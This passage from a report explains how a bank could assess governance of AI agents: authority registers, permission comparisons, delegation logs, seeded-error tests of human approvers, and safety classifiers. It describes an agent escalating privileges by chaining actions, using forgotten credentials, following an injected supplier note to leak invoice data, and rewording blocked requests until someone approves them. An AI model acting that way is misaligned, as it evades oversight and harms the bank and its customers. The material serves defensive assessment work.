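| ISO/IEC 42001 | Top management must assign responsibilities and authorities for relevant roles | Its controls include information for users and event logs | Risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, with no end date for a particular use |
| NIST AI RMF | Organisations define roles for human oversight, and for switching off a system that misbehaves | Documentation of the system's limits and of how people will use and oversee its output | Continuing monitoring and periodic review, at a frequency the organisation sets |
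| SP 800-53 | Access controls restrict each account to what the organisation has approved | Audit controls record events, mostly for later investigation | A senior official authorises the system before it runs and renews this at a set frequency. Other controls govern changes and incidents |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | The firm using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, who must be able to override or stop it | The system must log events automatically, and overseers must be able to understand its limits and interpret its output | The firm must monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a serious enough risk, but the articles set no end date |

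All four require an organisation to define roles in some form, but none specifies whether a clerk or a team leader may close a current account. SP 800-53 comes closest to enforcing an answer, because its access controls make the software block anyone who is not on the approved list. But the software will also enforce a bad list, such as one that lets all forty clerks close accounts.

The AI Act goes furthest on evidence. Article 14 requires that overseers can stay aware of the risk of relying too heavily on a system's output. A bank could satisfy much of this with good training and a clear manual but still show the clerk only a score and one line of text. SP 800-53 is the strongest on duration because it requires a named official to renew the authorisation. However, that authorisation covers a whole computer system, so it could remain valid even if the bank changed which accounts the system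 may close.

The AI Act's scope is also a problem in this example because its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating a person's creditworthiness but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. An EU bank's loan-scoring model would therefore be high-risk, but its fraud model probably would not.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet either, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, a firm can use Articles 12, 14 and 26 to plan its controls, but the assessor should grade only the controls the firm already has.

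### NIST's unfinished guidance for agents

NIST is developing overlays for AI, which are selections of controls from SP 800-53 adapted to a particular kind of system. An overlay for AI agents could save firms much of the work of deciding which access, audit and change controls matter most.

No overlay for agents was available from NIST's project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* as of 20 October 2026, when NIST last updated the project's page. The project lists five proposed uses: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. NIST had published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. The October update announced no new overlay, but it changed the project's name from COSAiS to COSIS to comply with the executive order that replaced "AI" with "SI".

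Even a finished overlay may not settle whether the bank's agent should have the right to close accounts. NIST intends the overlays to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. For the bank, that could mean preventing an attacker from taking over the agent and closing accounts. NIST has a separate initiative on agents' identity and authorisation.

### Whether existing rules are enough

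On 19 October 2026, the FCA said that existing rules apply to British financial firms' use of AI. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which holds named executives responsible for parts of the business. Yet the FCA found that some firms had deployed AI without settling who governed it.

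That finding could mean that firms neglected adequate rules, which resembles an operating failure, or that the rules were too general to make firms settle the matter, which resembles a design failure. If a rule required the bank to name who may close accounts and the bank never did, the bank failed to follow it. But the bank could name an accountable executive under the Senior Managers regime, and the FCA could be right that its rules apply, without anyone having decided which staff may close accounts.

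Koch and Wellbrock argue that governance frameworks state what an organisation must achieve, but not where in the software a check should run or what evidence would later prove that it ran. If a framework calls for human approval of important actions, for example, someone still has to decide whether the software asks for approval before it drafts a closure, before it sends the instruction, or only when the balance is above a certain amount.

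They propose four tests for deciding where a requirement belongs. Observability (*O*) means that the system can detect the relevant event before or as it happens. Decidability (*D*) means that the rule is clear enough for software to apply. Timeliness (*T*) means that there is time to intervene without defeating the task, and attestability (*A*) means that someone can reconstruct the evidence later. For a requirement *r*, their logic is:

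enforce while the system runs if *O*(*r*) ∧ *D*(*r*) ∧ *T*(*r*)

rely mainly on later checks if *A*(*r*) ∧ ¬(*O*(*r*) ∧ *D*(*r*) ∧ *T*(*r*))

The rule "Only a team leader may close an account" passes the tests for observability, decidability and timeliness, so the bank can build it into the software. "The reviewer must weigh the customer's explanation fairly" fails on decidability because a person has to judge whether the review was fair. The software could at most check that the reviewer opened the explanation. The bank can still keep the explanation and the reviewer's reasons so that someone can audit them.

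This helps an assessor find a rule that is written down but not enforced. However, it also weakens the complaint against the frameworks, because the right place for a check depends on the firm's software, and an international standard could hardly specify it for every firm.

The evidence behind the complaint is limited too. Koch and Wellbrock searched for sources on a single day in April 2026 and kept 24: fifteen research papers and nine official or reference documents. They coded each one by hand on eight features, then rated groups of sources as high, medium or low. They rated the ISO and NIST frameworks low for control while a system is running and medium for assurance. They acknowledged that they judged the ISO standards mainly from public summaries, because the full texts are not free. They also acknowledged that others still need to test whether different raters would agree.

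They also left SP 800-53 out of the 24. Its access controls operate at the moment of action, because they require a system to refuse any access the organisation has not approved. Koch and Wellbrock's results therefore support the narrower claim that the AI frameworks they reviewed rarely specify where a check runs. A firm that combines one of those frameworks with a security catalogue may have a smaller gap.

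Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method when they compared standards for government bodies in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*. They identified ten causes of failure and checked five frameworks for provisions against each. "Full" meant explicit controls or lines of accountability, "partial" meant general guidance that an organisation would have to adapt substantially, and "none" meant no relevant provision. Of the 50 ratings, 6 were full, 23 partial and 21 none.

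Those totals make the frameworks look worse than they may be for decision controls. Ten of the 21 "none" ratings concern alert fatigue and the unauthorised use of AI tools by staff, neither of which has much to do with who may act on an approved system's output. Three of the ten causes correspond more closely to the assessment's questions:

| Question | Closest cause of failure | Ratings across the five frameworks |
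|---|---|---|
| Who may act? | No unit is accountable for staff's use of AI | 5 partial |
| What evidence reaches them? | People cannot see how the AI reached its output | 2 full, 3 none |
| Until when does the authorisation hold? | Staff adopt AI faster than the organisation can update its rules | 1 partial, 4 none |

The match is loose, especially for duration, but much like the four texts above, the frameworks assign roles in general terms and leave the details to the organisation.

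The individual ratings warrant some caution. Salahuddin and colleagues relied on their own judgement and have not yet tested their list of causes through interviews or case studies. They gave the AI RMF a "full" rating for explaining AI decisions and credited its "Explain function", but the framework has no such function. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, as they correctly listed elsewhere. They also concluded that all five frameworks leave accountability for staff's use of AI unaddressed, although they rated all five "partial" in their table.

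Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) made a more specific criticism in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September. They argued that no published standard specifies how to state an agent's permitted actions, autonomy, setting and containment in a testable form. The group, which includes Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, was promoting its own standard format. The OCC has since suggested that banks write testable limits, but it leaves each bank to choose the format, so the criticism still largely holds.

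Their format describes the scope of a deployed agent *D* as:

*S*(*D*) = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*)

Here *T* is the agent's level of autonomy, *O* is the setting it may work in, *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and *C* is the set of controls that contain it. (*T*, *O* and *A* have different meanings in Koch and Wellbrock's tests.) For the bank's dormant-account agent, *T* might be acting without case-by-case approval, and *O* might be personal accounts with no activity for five years. *A*⁺ would include closing an account, *A*⁻ would include moving money to a third party, and *C* might include a block on accounts with balances above £100.

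An assessor can check whether each part is true. If the agent's login lets it move money to a third party, the bank's statement of what the agent may do is false, even if the agent has never used that permission. If the software has no block at £100, the statement about controls is false. An assessor would struggle to test a statement such as "the agent operates under appropriate oversight" this way.

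A firm can write its own rules before regulators or standards bodies agree on a format. For account closures that still need human approval, the bank could write: "Until 30 June, fraud team leaders may close personal current accounts on recommendations from version 4 of the fraud model, after reading the last ninety days of transactions and any explanation from the customer." The assessor can check the software and records against each part of that sentence.

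## Comparing access rights with authority to act

At a bank, managers usually write the rules about who may close an account and administrators grant the permissions, sometimes years apart, so the rules and permissions can differ. An assessor can find the differences by comparing both with logs of what people and programs did.

### Declared, permitted and performed

The bank keeps its rules in an authority register, a list of action types with the person, role or agent allowed to take each one, the limits and any end date. For a single actor, such as the agent that closes dormant accounts, the team draws up three sets:

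- *D* is the set of action types that the register declares for the agent.
- *P* is the set that the agent's accounts permit.
- *E* is the set that the logs show the agent performing during the test period.

All three sets must define actions the same way, including the limits. "Close a dormant account holding up to £100" and "close a dormant account holding more than £100" are separate types of action, because the agent may have authority only for the smaller balances.

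| Difference | Meaning | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|
| *P* \ *D* | Permitted but undeclared | Remove the permission, or have someone with the right to do so authorise the action |
| *D* \ *P* | Declared but impossible | Grant the permission or withdraw the authority, and find out how staff have coped without it |
| *E* \ *D* | Performed but undeclared | Review the past actions, then stop the practice or authorise it |

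*E* \ *P* should be empty, since the agent can't do what the software forbids. If it isn't empty, the team has missed a permission, or an administrator removed one after the agent used it.

Suppose the register declares 12 action types for the agent, its accounts permit 19, and 11 appear in both sets:

|*P* \ *D*| = 19 − 11 = 8

|*D* \ *P*| = 12 − 11 = 1

The agent therefore has eight excess permissions and one authority it cannot use. The logs record 13 types of action by the agent last quarter, three of them undeclared. Those three must be among the eight excess permissions, so the agent did not use the other five.

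The agent cannot reopen an account that it closed by mistake. The risk committee wanted customers to get their accounts back quickly, but nobody gave the agent permission to reopen them. Customers now wait for a clerk, and an engineer may be tempted to fix the delay by letting the agent use a more powerful login.

One of the five unused permissions lets the agent send money to a third party, which the register does not allow, so this control cannot be graded "works in practice". The bank should check whether a yearly task needs any of the five before removing them.

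The three undeclared actions are waiving a fee, changing a customer's postal address and marking an account as dormant. The bank may decide to authorise the fee waivers. Marking accounts as dormant is more dangerous, because an agent that can also close dormant accounts could make any account eligible for closure. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) calls this semantic privilege escalation, where each action in a sequence is authorised but their combined effect exceeds what the organisation intended.

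If the bank had declared both actions, the comparison would have found nothing wrong. So the team should also read the register and ask what the agent could achieve by combining its actions. The team should count individual actions too, since "three undeclared types" could cover three events or thirty thousand.

### Working out what an account can do

*P* is usually the hardest set to draw up, because an account can get its permissions in several ways. An administrator may grant them directly or through a role, a bundle of permissions for a particular job. Accounts and roles may also belong to groups, and one group may inherit permissions from another. Programs often use keys or tokens, which are data they present instead of a password.

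Let *C* be every credential the agent can use. For each credential *c*, let *G*(*c*) be everything granted to the account behind it, whether directly or through roles and groups, and let *S*(*c*) be any narrower limits on the credential itself. Then:

*P* = the union, over every *c* in *C*, of *G*(*c*) ∩ *S*(*c*)

A key with no limits of its own permits everything its account permits. Some systems also have rules that explicitly deny certain actions, and the team must subtract those actions.

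At the bank, the agent's 19 permitted actions come from three places:

| Source | Action types added | Declared | Undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's role, "Dormant Account Viewer" | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| The retail operations group, to which the role belongs | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| The old reporting program's key, in a file the agent can read | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 19 | 11 | 8 |

The "Dormant Account Viewer" role can close accounts, despite its name. An administrator might have added that permission to clear a backlog and kept the old name. A role's name indicates only what someone once intended it to allow, so the assessor should export the full list of permissions, including inherited ones. The team can then use the agent's credentials to attempt the eight excess actions and the supposedly impossible one in a test copy of the system.

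### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026, NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper for a project on applying existing identity standards to agents. It consists mostly of questions, including how an organisation could grant an agent only the access it needs when its actions are hard to predict, and how to link those actions to a human's authorisation. The plan was to begin with agents inside organisations and leave those from untrusted outside sources for later. An assessor can use the questions, but the paper contains no requirements to test against.

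NIST's August blog post *Back to the Future*, which drew on the public comments, warns that organisations are repeating old mistakes with agents. The four mistakes in the table all interfere with the three-set comparison.

| Practice | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| People share their own logins with agents | *E* mixes the person's actions with the agent's |
| Agents carry long-lived keys and tokens | Anyone who obtains a copy gains the same permissions, so the bank may not know everyone who has them |
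| Agents have overly broad access | *P* is much larger than *D* |
| Agents run under users' local accounts | The agent gains the user's permissions, and the logs may name only the user |

The post recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, linked to the person or system operating it. Tokens should expire quickly and work only for specific services. NIST also warns that an agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. The bank's search for keys therefore has to cover every file the agent can read, including logs.

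It advises organisations preparing for agents to evaluate their current identity practices against existing standards, because agents will make any weaknesses worse. The bank could start by comparing *D*, *P* and *E* for its forty clerks and the old reporting program. If it cannot say which clerks should be able to close accounts, it has no sound basis for deciding what an agent may do on a clerk's behalf.

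The post is based on public comments and discussions with industry and gives no figures for how common each mistake is. NIST promised another post on the principles of agent identity and authorisation. The project's main product will be a practice guide with worked examples from its laboratories.

### Following a delegation

Suppose a bank clerk asks an AI customer-service agent to find out why an account closed. That agent passes the request to a records agent, which searches the bank's database. The database could treat the records agent as the clerk, or as a separate program working for her.

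If the records agent uses the clerk's login, it is impersonating her. The database gives it all her rights and records that she ran the search. If the agent instead acts on her behalf, it presents its own credentials and proof of whose request it is handling. The database can then set different limits for the agent and record both identities.

Each step should also pass on only the rights that the next step needs. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, defines the authority behind an action as the intersection of everyone's authority along the chain. If *A*₀ is the clerk's authority and *A*₁ to *A*ₖ are the agents', then:

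*A* = *A*₀ ∩ *A*₁ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₖ

| Actor | Authority |
|---|---|
| Clerk | Read records, freeze accounts |
| Customer-service agent | Read records, freeze accounts, email customers |
| Records agent | Read records, export records, delete records |
| Intersection | Read records |

If the database checks only the records agent's rights, a clerk could ask the customer-service agent to have the records agent delete a record that she has no right to delete herself. To test for this, the assessor can log in to a test copy as a clerk and request such a deletion through both agents. The database should refuse, and its log should identify the clerk and both agents.

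An agent that runs overnight may have no clerk at the start of its chain. The chain should then begin with the risk committee's authorisation, and the agent's records should refer to that authorisation. NIST's post mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that is meant to carry this kind of information from step to step and narrow the rights along the way.

### Separating proposals from execution

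Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no person or program can complete it alone. If one agent both proposes and executes account closures, a single mistake or a malicious instruction hidden in a customer's message can close an account.

Using two agents may not solve the problem. If both run under the same service account, either can do the other's job. Even with separate service accounts, the same hidden instruction could mislead both. The second step needs its own credentials and a check that the first agent cannot influence, such as a fixed rule that compares the account's last transaction date with the five-year limit.

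*Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) describes a similar separation, designed for teams that investigate cyberattacks. An AI model drafts a search of the organisation's security data, but a separate program, the broker, decides whether to run it. The broker checks the user's identity, the data source, the time range and the likely cost. It can then approve, change or reject the search, or refer it to a person. The system records each stage, from the original request to what the analyst did with the results.

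The design covers only searches that read data. De La Cruz and colleagues wanted separate governance for actions such as disabling an account, which could do more damage. They presented a design and a plan for evaluating it, but did not claim to have shown that it works in production. They said that showing this would require an organisation to replay past incidents, run simulated attacks and try the system alongside analysts before a limited launch.

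To test its own separation, the bank can search *P* for any credential that allows both proposing and executing a closure. It can also sample closures from the logs and check whether the proposal and the approval came from different people or programs, tracing any delegation back to its start. Human approval counts as a separate step here, although a tired reviewer may approve everything.

### Decisions that access management cannot see

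Suppose a team leader asks a chatbot whether an account looks fraudulent. It answers yes, and she closes the account without checking further. She has the authority to close accounts, her login permits it, and the log correctly names her, so all three sets agree, even though the chatbot's answer effectively decided the closure. The access system cannot detect the chatbot's role because the chatbot never accessed the account.

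To find such cases, the bank could ask on the closure form whether the team leader used AI advice and, if so, from which system. An assessor could compare a sample of the forms with the chatbot's logs, where the bank has them, and interview the staff involved.

People can also influence decisions without appearing in the access records. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) describes a company whose policy requires a regional director to approve discounts above 10%. The software still assigns this permission to the previous director and blocks the new one from approving anything, which makes her approval a declared but impossible action. Sales staff still take difficult cases to her predecessor because they trust him. He has no formal authority over prices, and neither the policy nor the new director's permissions would reveal his role.

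Shariff proposes recording authority separately from permissions. Each record would contain the actor, the action, the thing acted on, the scope and the justification, such as a policy or a specific delegation. It would also include a score for how far practice has moved from the documented rule. To estimate the score, the company would compare a year of recorded approvals with emails and notes, map who communicates with whom, and ask staff whom they would consult about a borderline case.

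The discount example is hypothetical. Shariff, an independent researcher, had planned a pilot but not yet run it. The interviews are the easiest part to copy. A bank should consider its employees' privacy before mapping their correspondence.

### Whether the logs identify who acted, and for whom

A log may show which program changed a record but not who authorised the change. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the attribution gap. It cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The paper argues that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack this accountability. That inference is too strong, because the 28% excludes organisations that can trace actions in most but not all of their environments.

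Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, propose a measure that a firm can calculate for itself:

attribution completeness = actions with a fully recovered chain of responsibility / all actions examined

To measure attribution completeness, the assessor can choose 59 changes at random from the bank's database, rather than from the agents' logs, and try to trace each one to the person or committee that authorised it. If 42 traces succeed, attribution completeness is 42/59, or about 71%.

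*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging both agents' identities, the task that led to the call, the rights used and the outcome whenever one agent calls another. *SARC* adds the original requester and the rules that the system checked. The log should also include refused attempts. Otherwise, an agent that rewords a blocked request until someone approves it will look the same in the log as one that got approval on its first attempt.

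Nian and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot determine from a log whether anyone broke a rule if none of the relevant records contains a field the rule depends on. For example, if only team leaders may request closures and the log never records the requester, the log cannot show whether staff complied, however many entries it has. The assessor should also check whether *P* allows the agent to edit its own log, because the log is less reliable as evidence if the agent can rewrite it.

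Checking and logging an agent's actions can add little delay. Nian and colleagues report results for Aegis, a program that checks each action before an agent takes it and keeps a signed record. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds across 1,000 actions. However, it recorded only the agent that acted and its session, not the full chain of delegation.

Reconstructing the chain afterwards is much harder. Nian and colleagues also describe a method that hides statistical signals in the text each agent writes. When they removed all the agents' identifiers, the method correctly attributed only 21% to 24% of the material, compared with 4% or less for the alternatives.

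*Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) compares ordinary logs with logs that link each agent's choices, messages and effects. The test measured how well each kind of log could be used to identify the agent at fault after an incident, across 15 combinations of communication protocol and type of risk. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed culprits and false accusations, was 29.7% for ordinary logs and 95.5% for linked logs. The linked logs came from the paper's own system in a controlled test, so a firm should not expect the same improvement in live use.

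Even a complete chain may not explain why an agent acted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tools for tracing agents, found that none of the systems it compared could explain how evidence, tools and messages jointly shaped an agent's behaviour.

### The claim that frameworks lose 30% of the evidence

Chu's survey reports that all the agent frameworks in one evaluation lost at least 30% of the evidence needed to reconstruct cause and effect, even in normal operation. Chu credits this finding to a benchmark by "Garcia et al.", but the reference number is for a different paper, *Agent Audit* by Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026).

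Zhang and colleagues built a scanner that looks for security flaws in an agent's code and settings before the agent runs. They tested it on 22 samples containing 42 known vulnerabilities. It found 40 and raised six false alarms. They did not measure how much evidence agents' logs lose, and the paper contains no 30% figure.

The mistake may be only a wrong reference number, but at least two nearby citations in Chu's survey also name authors who don't match the entries in its reference list. Without the original study, readers can't examine its method or tell which frameworks it covered. The 30% figure is therefore unverified, and a firm should not use it as a benchmark.

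The bank can measure its own losses instead. In a test copy, it can run 100 scripted requests that each pass from a clerk to one agent, then to a second agent, then to the database. Each request has three links, so there are 300 in total. If the logs preserve 240 of them, the bank has lost 20% of the links. But if the 60 missing links all belong to different requests, only 40 of the 100 requests have a complete chain, so attribution completeness is 40%.

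## Testing whether human approval works

Many firms rely on an employee, such as a team leader, to notice a bad AI recommendation and stop it. Access records can prove that an authorised team leader clicked "accept", but not that she considered the case. An assessor should test whether she can notice and stop bad recommendations, and how often she does.

### What an approver needs

An approver needs relevant information, the competence to judge it, enough time, and real power to refuse without harming her prospects. The table lists checks for these conditions at the imaginary bank.

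| Condition | Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information | Give an experienced investigator only what is on the approver's screen, and ask her to decide ten past cases | She needs records that the screen doesn't provide |
| Competence | Ask approvers what the risk score means and when it tends to be wrong | They can't name a kind of case that the model handles badly |
| Time | Compare the time spent on each case with the time a careful review takes | Approvers accept cases faster than anyone could read the transactions |
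| Power to refuse | Reject a dummy recommendation in a test copy and follow it for a week | The account closes anyway, or the recommendation returns until someone accepts it |
| No penalty | Read approvers' targets and appraisals, and find out what followed real refusals | The bank rewards clerks for clearing cases, whatever they decide |

Manheim and Homewood argue that, to be competent, overseers generally need to understand a system's inputs and outputs, how its parts interact, and how it responds to change. For example, if several large transfers raise the risk score, a clerk should know that the model may flag someone who has just sold a house, but she doesn't need to know the mathematics behind the score.

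Even a small penalty can discourage people from refusing a recommendation. If accepting takes one click but refusing requires a written explanation and a call to a supervisor, a clerk with an hourly target has a good reason not to refuse, although refusals are allowed.

*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes three ways authorisation can fail. A recommendation may take effect by default, the approver may be unable to question it, or the record may name whoever signed but not the grounds they accepted. The bank could have all three problems, because its software accepts untouched recommendations after three days, its clerks see only a score and one line of explanation, and its log contains only a login and a time.

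Hill offers a theory and has no data on how common these failures are, but the team can count them at the bank by looking for closures that went ahead without a click and approvals with no recorded reason. Hill also thinks an approver needs to be able to alter or limit an action as well as refuse it. For example, a clerk may want to freeze an account while she phones the customer, but she can't if the screen has only "accept" and "reject" buttons.

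### How well people catch bad recommendations

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. It also cites Stevenson's 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits, so people don't always defer to a system for long.

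Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The system was either one programmed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated. Gaudeul and colleagues reported in a conference abstract that participants followed the advice only 55% of the time. But participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

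The EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that the fair system reduced gender bias, although participants' own prejudices still affected their choices. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the European Commission concluded that they needed guidance on when to override the AI. A bank that tells clerks to "use judgement" should therefore give examples of when to refuse.

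Better information can help reviewers. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A malicious note from a supplier causes the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and ask permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

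Each of four groups had 20 people and saw different information:

| What reviewers saw | Bad actions approved | Good actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of what the action would do and links to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

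Most of the improvement came from simply giving reviewers the evidence. Assembling it for them may have helped further, but the adjusted reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Assembly made no difference for violations that depended on several linked steps, where each group approved 7 out of 30. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may get used to approving when violations are rare. Half the proposals in their study were bad, so reviewers at a bank could do worse if violations there are rarer.

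*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks. Results also vary between settings. An article in The Parliament Magazine reports that child welfare experts in the UK corrected an algorithm's mistakes, but that human oversight failed to prevent discrimination in policing, medicine and sentencing. It also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

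In a policy brief on the EU's draft AI Act, Walter (2023) argued that organisations should use human monitors only where they have proof that monitors prevent harm in that case. Article 14 of the final Act addresses overreliance on AI, but a firm still needs evidence about its own reviewers. Walter's rule may be too strict if it means removing reviewers until that evidence exists, because they may be catching some errors. A bank, for example, can keep them and grade the control "designed but unproven".

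### Why a high approval rate proves little

The AI company Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. It originally asked the user's permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

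These rates could mean that users weren't reading the requests, or that nearly all the requests were harmless. Suppose the bank's model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves 97%. A careless reviewer who rejects 30 at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the errors on average (30 × 0.03 = 0.9).

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, which means many do object when they review a whole approach. But a plan gives people more to disagree with, including matters of preference, so the 3% rejection rate for individual requests doesn't prove that users were careless with them.

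### Running a seeded-error test

To tell a perfect reviewer from a careless one, the team has to know which recommendations are wrong, so in a seeded-error test it inserts wrong ones itself.

Anthropic commissioned a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

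Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is consistent with approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention because they have approved so many requests. However, the testers didn't have their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than people doing their normal work.

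At the bank, the team should base the test errors on real mistakes, such as account closures that the bank later reversed. One test case could recommend closing the account of a customer who has just sold a house, and another could show the reviewer transactions from someone with a similar name. Some errors should be easy to spot and others hard. Before the test, two experienced investigators should independently confirm that a reviewer could catch each error from the information on the screen.

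No seeded error should be able to close a real account. The team can use fictitious customers and have the software block the closure of their accounts, whatever the reviewer clicks. The team should try the block in a test copy of the system first, and remove the fictitious cases from the bank's statistics afterwards.

The bank may tell reviewers that it runs occasional tests, but not when they happen or which cases are false. Supervisors shouldn't know these details either, because they might warn the reviewers. The errors should arrive through the normal queue and be rare enough to avoid suspicion. If the bank handles 300 requests a day, 20 errors over 20 working days make up about one case in 300. The team should spread the errors across the day, including the last hour of a shift.

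The team then calculates two rates:

catch rate = seeded errors caught / all seeded errors

false-alarm rate = correct recommendations rejected / all correct recommendations checked

The false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct recommendations that clerks reject, matters because a clerk who rejects everything catches every error. To measure it, an investigator can identify 200 ordinary recommendations that were correct. If the clerks rejected 10 of them, the rate is 5%.

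Suppose the clerks catch 14 of the 20 seeded errors. The catch rate, *c*, is 14/20, or 70%. With so few errors, the team should also calculate a range, and the Wilson interval works well for small samples. For *n* errors, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

[*c* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives a range of about 48% to 85%. If the bank needs its clerks to catch 90% of errors, they have clearly fallen short. If it needs them to catch half, the result is promising but not conclusive. Catching 56 out of 80 errors would also be 70%, but would narrow the range to about 59% to 79%.

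The team should spread the errors among several clerks so that the result doesn't depend on one person. Two or three errors each are too few to rank individuals, so the bank should use the result to judge the control, not individual clerks. Staff may also resent a test that feels like a trap, so the bank should explain it to everyone afterwards.

The bank can also use the two rates to estimate the effect of its approval step. If 3% of its 300 daily recommendations are wrong, that is nine errors a day. A 70% catch rate would let about three of them through, assuming the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. A 5% false-alarm rate would stop about 15 correct closures a day.

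### Checking the workload

The bank can rule out some approval arrangements with simple arithmetic. If 300 requests arrive each day and a careful review takes three minutes, the reviewers need 15 hours:

300 × 3 minutes = 900 minutes = 15 hours

At three minutes per case, a clerk who can spend six hours a day on reviews has time for 120 cases, so the bank needs two and a half clerks to review 300 cases a day. If it assigns only one, she has 72 seconds per case. The team should repeat the calculation for the busiest days, because the caseload may be above average at the end of the quarter.

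The three-minute figure should come from timing experienced staff as they review cases properly. The log isn't a good source, because if clerks have been rushing for months, a rushed review will look normal. The team can then compare the logged times with the three-minute figure. A clerk who approves 300 cases in 100 minutes spends 20 seconds on each on average, and the bank should not describe this as a full review.

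How closely people check may also change during the day. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that the attention they gave to agents depended on perceived risk, trust, time and fatigue. An organisation could compare review times and catch rates at 10am and 5pm to look for problems that the daily average hides.

### Whether automatic limits should replace approval

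If people miss so many errors, a firm could let software handle routine actions. Anthropic has made this the default for many Claude Code users. An AI model called a classifier blocks actions it classifies as dangerous and lets the rest proceed. Anthropic reported that, in its experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It missed 6 that testers had caught.

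Hossain and colleagues also tested software that blocked any action it classified as a violation or could not assess. Across 120 attacks on each of two agents, successful attacks fell from 52 to 6 for one and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

Anthropic had an interest in a good result and did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Its classifier did less well in an earlier evaluation, missing 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic cautioned that the classifier was not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

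Manheim and Homewood point out that automatic limits also depend on people, because someone has to define beforehand what the system may do. If the bank lets an agent close dormant accounts holding up to £100, someone has to choose that amount and check later whether it was sensible. The assessor can apply the same five conditions to that person.

People can also set limits that are too loose. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking for approval. Anthropic found that many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command, and its classifier now ignores the broad ones.

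*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three arrangements. In a simulation, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

| Arrangement | People | Actions beyond the task that were blocked |
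|---|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 34 | 59.6% |
| An AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user | 44 | 53.9% |
| The user set standing rules in advance | 35 | 39.6% |

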